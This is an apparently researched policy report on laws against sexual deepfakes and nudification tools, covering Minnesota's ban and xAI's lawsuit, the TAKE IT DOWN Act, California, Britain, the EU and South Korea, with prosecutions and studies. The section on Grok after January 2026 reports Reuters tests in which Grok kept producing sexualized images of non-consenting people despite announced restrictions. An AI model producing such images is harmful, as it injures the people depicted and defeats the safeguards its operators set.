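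The definition of an intimate part, by contrast, became wider. It now applies to many of the bikini pictures that federal law misses, because they show an inner thigh or most of a breast that was covered in the original. It also applies to a man's bare chest. The wider definition entered the House bill only after the Grok scandal, in the version that came out of committee in mid-March 2026. No legislator seems to have said that Grok was the reason for the change, but the timing is consistent with that. Later that month RAINN, a group that campaigns against sexual violence, gave legislators an estimate that users of one social media site's new AI tool had made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The wider definition is the part of the law that xAI found easiest to attack.

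### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad. As an example, it used an image of bare-chested politicians, including the president and vice president. By xAI's reading, which News From The States quoted, the picture showed an "intimate part" of each of them.

The state's fullest answer is the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argued that the law exempts satire because it covers only images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown. Some satire could still meet that test, which concerns only the body part. A viewer may know that the president never stood in a boxing ring and still believe the chest is his. The state added that a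 satirist could make the picture in Photoshop instead. A satirist with the skill could, but exempting Photoshop would also protect an equally skilled maker of fake pornography, even though the state argued that the harm occurs the moment anyone nudifies a picture.

The state had a better reply on partial nudity. A swimmer who poses in a small swimsuit has chosen to be seen that way, while a person photographed fully dressed has not, and the law is meant to protect that choice. But the text makes no exception for consent. If an adult asks an AI tool for a nude picture of herself, the company would break the law by making it. The state's answer was that she could take a photograph of herself instead.

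The law also doesn't require that the company know or intend anything. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that xAI had strong arguments because a company could be liable even if it was trying to prevent nudification. If ten users got past an otherwise effective filter, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. The state replied that xAI knew very well what its product was doing. By its own count, xAI had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026. Those numbers are good evidence against xAI, but a court weighing overbreadth must also consider how the same rule applies to more careful companies.

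Minnesota also argued that none of xAI's own speech was at stake and that the company could not speak for users whose conduct it said it forbade. If courts accept that argument, they may never decide whether the law is too broad. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reports that the federal government filed a statement comparing the ban with federal law.

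So far the rulings have mostly been about timing. On 31 July, District Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request to suspend the law immediately because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to go to court (Frank, *Order*, 2026). Opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which had the same start date, had gone to court in May and June. Frank refused xAI again on 4 September, writing that if it had truly feared irreparable harm, he did "not doubt it would have acted more quickly" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the public interest favored the state. He called the constitutional questions "complex" (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026) and did not discuss who was likely to win on them (AI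 Challenge Watch, case timeline in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as Reuters reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). No later ruling has been reported.

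In February the same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a 2023 law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have thought a three-month delay was excusable, or they may have had doubts about the ban itself. Courts normally consider the likely outcome before they suspend a law during an appeal, so the order suggests that Minnesota could lose, but the evidence is weak because the court gave no reasons.

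### Tool bans in Britain and the EU

Britain and the European Union have proposed similar but narrower bans. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudification tools, and said in January that it would do so through its Crime and Policing Bill. It described the target as tools designed to make intimate images without consent. That wording protects general software better than Minnesota's, but it might also miss Grok, which people use for many other things. In March 2026, the European Parliament backed adding nudification systems to the practices that the AI Act prohibits. Its version exempted systems with effective safeguards against such use, which would give companies a defense that Minnesota's law does not. Both plans were still at the legislative stage that spring.

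### California's election laws

In July 2024 Musk shared a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, in which a clone of her voice said she was the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom responded that such a video should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill to ban it. In September he signed two bills. One prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive election deepfakes and required a label on parody. The other required large platforms to block or label such material around elections.

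Christopher Kohls, who had made the video, sued at once. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law within weeks, noting that the label would have been large enough to fill Kohls's screen. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it violated the First Amendment. The state had argued that voters needed protection from lies that spread faster than anyone could correct them. Mendez thought counter-speech and narrower rules could deal with much of that danger.

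### Did speed cause the faults?

Minnesota's legislature had a year to revise its bill but fixed only some of these faults, which suggests that haste did not cause the rest. The carelessly worded first draft was replaced by a better one, but the bill's most contested feature, a definition that covers a man's chest, became broader. The bill never gained an exception for consent or any test of what the company knew. Legislators had already had the bill for a year when Representative Jessica Hanson presented it in February 2026 and said "we can't really afford to wait any longer", and it passed by 197 votes to 1.

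The charge of haste fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act better. The House voted more than ten weeks after the Senate, which left plenty of time to write a penalty for false removal requests. But any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate, where a single objection could have blocked quick passage, and the previous version had already failed. The sponsors also had a popular bill, a first lady campaigning for it and a policy window that might close. The removal rule was rushed in the sense that they had reason not to risk the bill to fix the rule, even though the bill as a whole did not pass quickly.

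The faults in California's laws are harder to blame on haste. The bills predated the Harris video, and Newsom cited a parody as the kind of content he wanted to outlaw. With more time, the legislature might have required a smaller label, but it would still have had to decide whether to regulate parody at all.

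## What the laws have changed so far

Nobody knows how many sexual deepfakes people make, because many circulate in private chats and the victims may never find out. One study has tried to measure what happened on public forums around the time the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. The remaining evidence comes from court cases, official announcements and police counts, which show more about what officials did than about how much abuse there was.

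### Three websites in 2025

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. A week later, on 5 May, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites closed, saying a critical service provider had cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) asked whether posting fell on other sites. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and on two pornography sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

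A site can grow for many reasons, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison group, rather than relying on raw counts. They averaged other sections of the same site, mostly for ordinary pornography, weighting them to match the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. They assumed that the deepfake section would have kept following that average if nothing had happened.

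Suppose one ordinary section gets 1,000 posts a week, another gets 2,000, and the deepfake section gets 1,500, halfway between them. If the ordinary sections later rise to 1,100 and 2,100, the method predicts 1,600 for the deepfake section. If it actually gets 2,300, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts a week.

To test whether such a gap might be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it were the one affected. They then ranked the sections by how much each differed from its prediction after 28 April, relative to how much it had differed before.

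| Section | Weekly posts compared with prediction | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, request board | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

The changes in "Fakes" and "Celebrities" were not statistically significant. The 4chan result is less certain than its size suggests. It ranked first among ten boards, which would happen by chance one time in ten. That misses the usual one-in-twenty standard, although with only ten boards no result could have met it. The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts from the request board and found that 86 percent asked for a sexual fake. Users often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate, so most victims seemed to be private individuals.

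The study gives good reason to doubt that the vote and the closure reduced posting on these sites. It is much weaker evidence that the Act increased posting, although the researchers sometimes describe the result that way. The method cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure, which would naturally have sent some users to other sites. British regulators were also starting to enforce the Online Safety Act, with a first deadline for websites on 16 March. Posting on Site A began to diverge from the predicted level at about that time, six weeks before the House voted. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, the estimated gap was 763 posts a week. 4chan also had an outage from 14 to 25 April.

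Another problem with the comparison is that AI image tools improved and spread throughout 2025, so a section for AI images would probably have outgrown ordinary pornography even without a new law.

Migration from the closed site probably doesn't account for the whole increase. According to an earlier count, that site had about 48,700 posts over roughly seven years, or some 130 a week. It may have been busier towards the end, but Site A alone gained more than five times that number.

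The data end on 30 September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to start removing images, so they cannot show whether the removal rule works. By then, the criminal ban had been in force for only four months, and no court had convicted anyone under it. The researchers' findings about individual sites do suggest where removal will be difficult. Site A offers no way to request it, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request. Site B generally seems to honor removal requests.

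### Federal prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes a campaign against at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. Strahler sent one woman's coworkers a fake video of her having sex with her father, and he threatened to circulate fakes of other victims unless their mothers sent him nude photos of themselves. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual images.

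In September a court sentenced him to 15 years, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. We can learn little about the Act from that sentence, because it also covers cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, while publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years. The ban was also in force for only the last few weeks of the campaign. Still, Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, so the Act let prosecutors charge him for publishing the fakes themselves.

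In May 2026 federal agents arrested two more men, a 51-year-old from New Jersey and a 20-year-old from Texas. CP24's *Two men charged with creating AI-generated porn under new law targeting deepfakes* (2026) describes the cases as apparently unconnected. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that the men posted thousands of images and videos of celebrities, elected officials and people they knew. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, a July 2026 review of the court records, reports that the younger man allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women and girls, some with images made from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. Beck counted only these three defendants under the Act at that point.

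Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites, seizing two domains in June that had carried hundreds of thousands of fakes of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first seizure under the law. Italian police had reported the site to the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a man in Nice. The case partly answers the worry about foreign sites, since American authorities can sometimes seize a web address even when its operators live abroad. Operators who have kept copies can still set up at a new address.

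The figure of three defendants undercounts federal cases over AI nudes, because prosecutors can charge the same conduct as cyberstalking. A grand jury indicted a New York man on that charge in June, according to the Justice Department's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images* (2026). The Justice Department's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty* describes another cyberstalking case and gives the maximum sentence as five years. When the evidence shows repeated harassment, that charge is more attractive to prosecutors than one with a two-year maximum.

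Beck thought the Act useful against the most prolific offenders but doubted how well it would work in isolated cases. The scandals that led to the law were mostly isolated cases. In Westfield and Aledo the suspects were schoolmates, and federal prosecutors rarely charge minors. A girl targeted by a schoolmate will probably get more help from the removal rule, if it works.

### The removal rule since May 2026

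The FTC (2026) began enforcing the rule on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make them. A week earlier, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had reminded 15 large companies of the deadline, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X.

The agency then wrote to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) dates the letters to 20 May. The FTC (2026) said these companies appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to ask them to remove images. This was a creative use of a removal rule written for platforms, but the rule doesn't ban the tools, so a company could add a request form, honor the requests and go on selling fake nudes. The rule also provides no way to recall a picture that a customer has saved and sent to friends.

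In September, the FTC was still inviting victims to complain in its guide *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October, the FTC (2026) announced that a court had temporarily halted a business that allegedly misled victims of sextortion, or sexual blackmail, by promising to identify the criminals and end the attacks. That case concerned deceptive advertising, and the agency does not appear to have sued any platform under the removal rule by early December.

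Six months without a lawsuit may mean that platforms are complying, that investigations take time or that the FTC is reluctant to act. The agency could help settle this by publishing how many complaints it has received and how long platforms took to respond, but it doesn't seem to have done so. There is also no public count of lawful pictures that platforms removed by mistake, so the critics' main prediction remains untested.

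### Grok after January 2026

Grok kept producing sexualized pictures of real people after xAI announced its restrictions on 14 January. Reuters reporters tested it with clothed photos of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 near the end of the month. The reporters chose requests to test the limits, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the restrictions clearly failed to block many such requests.

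There is less evidence from later in the year. Beck wrote in July that X users frequently commented on women's ordinary photos to ask Grok for inappropriate versions, but did not say how often Grok produced them. That same week X sued a Grok user whom police had arrested over the exploitation of minors. The 50,000 account suspensions that xAI reported to the Minnesota court suggest that many people were still trying, but do not show how many succeeded. No published test from the autumn seems to repeat the Reuters test, so it is uncertain how much Grok's behavior has improved.

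X has had to obey the removal rule since May, but the rule generally doesn't cover bikini pictures.

### South Korea

South Korea went further than the United States by punishing people who view sexual deepfakes as well as those who make them. In August 2024, journalists and students exposed Telegram groups, many organized by school or university, in which users traded sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and female soldiers. One channel had about 220,000 members.

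On 26 September the National Assembly passed amendments that made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such material, with up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (about $22,500 at the time). They also raised the maximum sentence for making it from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the maker intended to distribute it.

The day before the vote, the Assembly's judiciary committee added the word "knowingly" to the clause on possession and viewing. Critics objected that offenders would claim not to have known what a file was, and legislators removed the word on the floor. Even without the word, Korean criminal law generally requires intent, so a person who opened an unlabeled file by accident should still have a defense. But the legislature added and removed an important safeguard within about a day, which left little time to consider how courts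 would interpret the result.

National Police Agency figures show a steep increase in reported deepfake sex crimes. The daily averages in the table are calculated from the agency's counts.

| Period | Cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 0.5 |
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 445 | 1.9 |
| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | 367 | 12.7 |
| 26 September to 31 December 2024 | 390 | 4.0 |
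| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 4.3 |

Police began a special crackdown on 28 August, and reports jumped almost sevenfold before the Assembly had voted, so the new law cannot have caused the increase. It probably reflects more reporting rather than a sevenfold rise in the number of deepfakes being made. Victims had just learned from the news that such groups existed, some searched for images of themselves and found older ones, and police were now asking victims to come forward.

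Arrests depend even more on what the police do. They arrested 682 suspects in 2024, 548 of them teenagers. More officers on these cases will produce more arrests even if the abuse stays the same. The amendments also criminalized some conduct that had been legal, such as viewing, so police could count it as a crime.

The abuse itself may still have increased. The state-backed center that helps victims remove images handled 1,384 cases of faked or edited pictures in 2024, up from 423 in 2023. Publicity affects that number too, but it includes people who never went to the police. Reports also settled at about eight times their 2023 level. These figures show no sign that the law has reduced the abuse, though a modest reduction might not show up in them. Repeated surveys asking young people whether anyone had made a fake of them would be better evidence.

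### The supply of tools

Most of these laws apply to the person who makes or shares an image, or to the platform where it appears. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) argue that these laws overlook the people who supply the tools to make the images. They analyzed about 282,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On Reddit, they found links to 54 commercial nudification apps. On 4chan, users shared 156 small add-on files that adapt an image model to reproduce a particular person. The files covered 141 female celebrities.

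Users also taught one another. Medeiros and colleagues linked 56 percent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images to people who shared guides and solved technical problems. Many forum members knew about the laws and were unconcerned. Someone who teaches others but never publishes a fake may commit no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a request to remove one picture does not remove the file that can generate more.

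*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that support the abuse, including app stores, search engines and payment processors. The paper reviews federal law and 63 state laws and finds that several states ban creating a fake without making clear whether the creator is the user who uploads a photo, the company that runs the app or the developer of the underlying model.

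Enforcement has only begun, and some of it already reaches suppliers. The FTC sent its warning letters to nudification companies, and in July San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudification apps from their stores. A law can also affect the supply of tools it doesn't mention. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that a large public library of image models tightened its policies in anticipation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Medeiros and colleagues cite that library's policy on real people as proof that hosts can act effectively.

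That reply is reasonable for commercial apps, which need app stores, advertising and a way to take payment. It is much less convincing for models people have already downloaded to their own computers, where no company can block a request. Laws aimed directly at tools also risk prohibiting lawful uses. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agreed that nudification apps deserve public contempt but called Minnesota's ban "ridiculously overbroad".

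Researchers could test part of the reply by repeating the forum study with data from after the removal rule took effect. Nobody appears to have published such a study yet.
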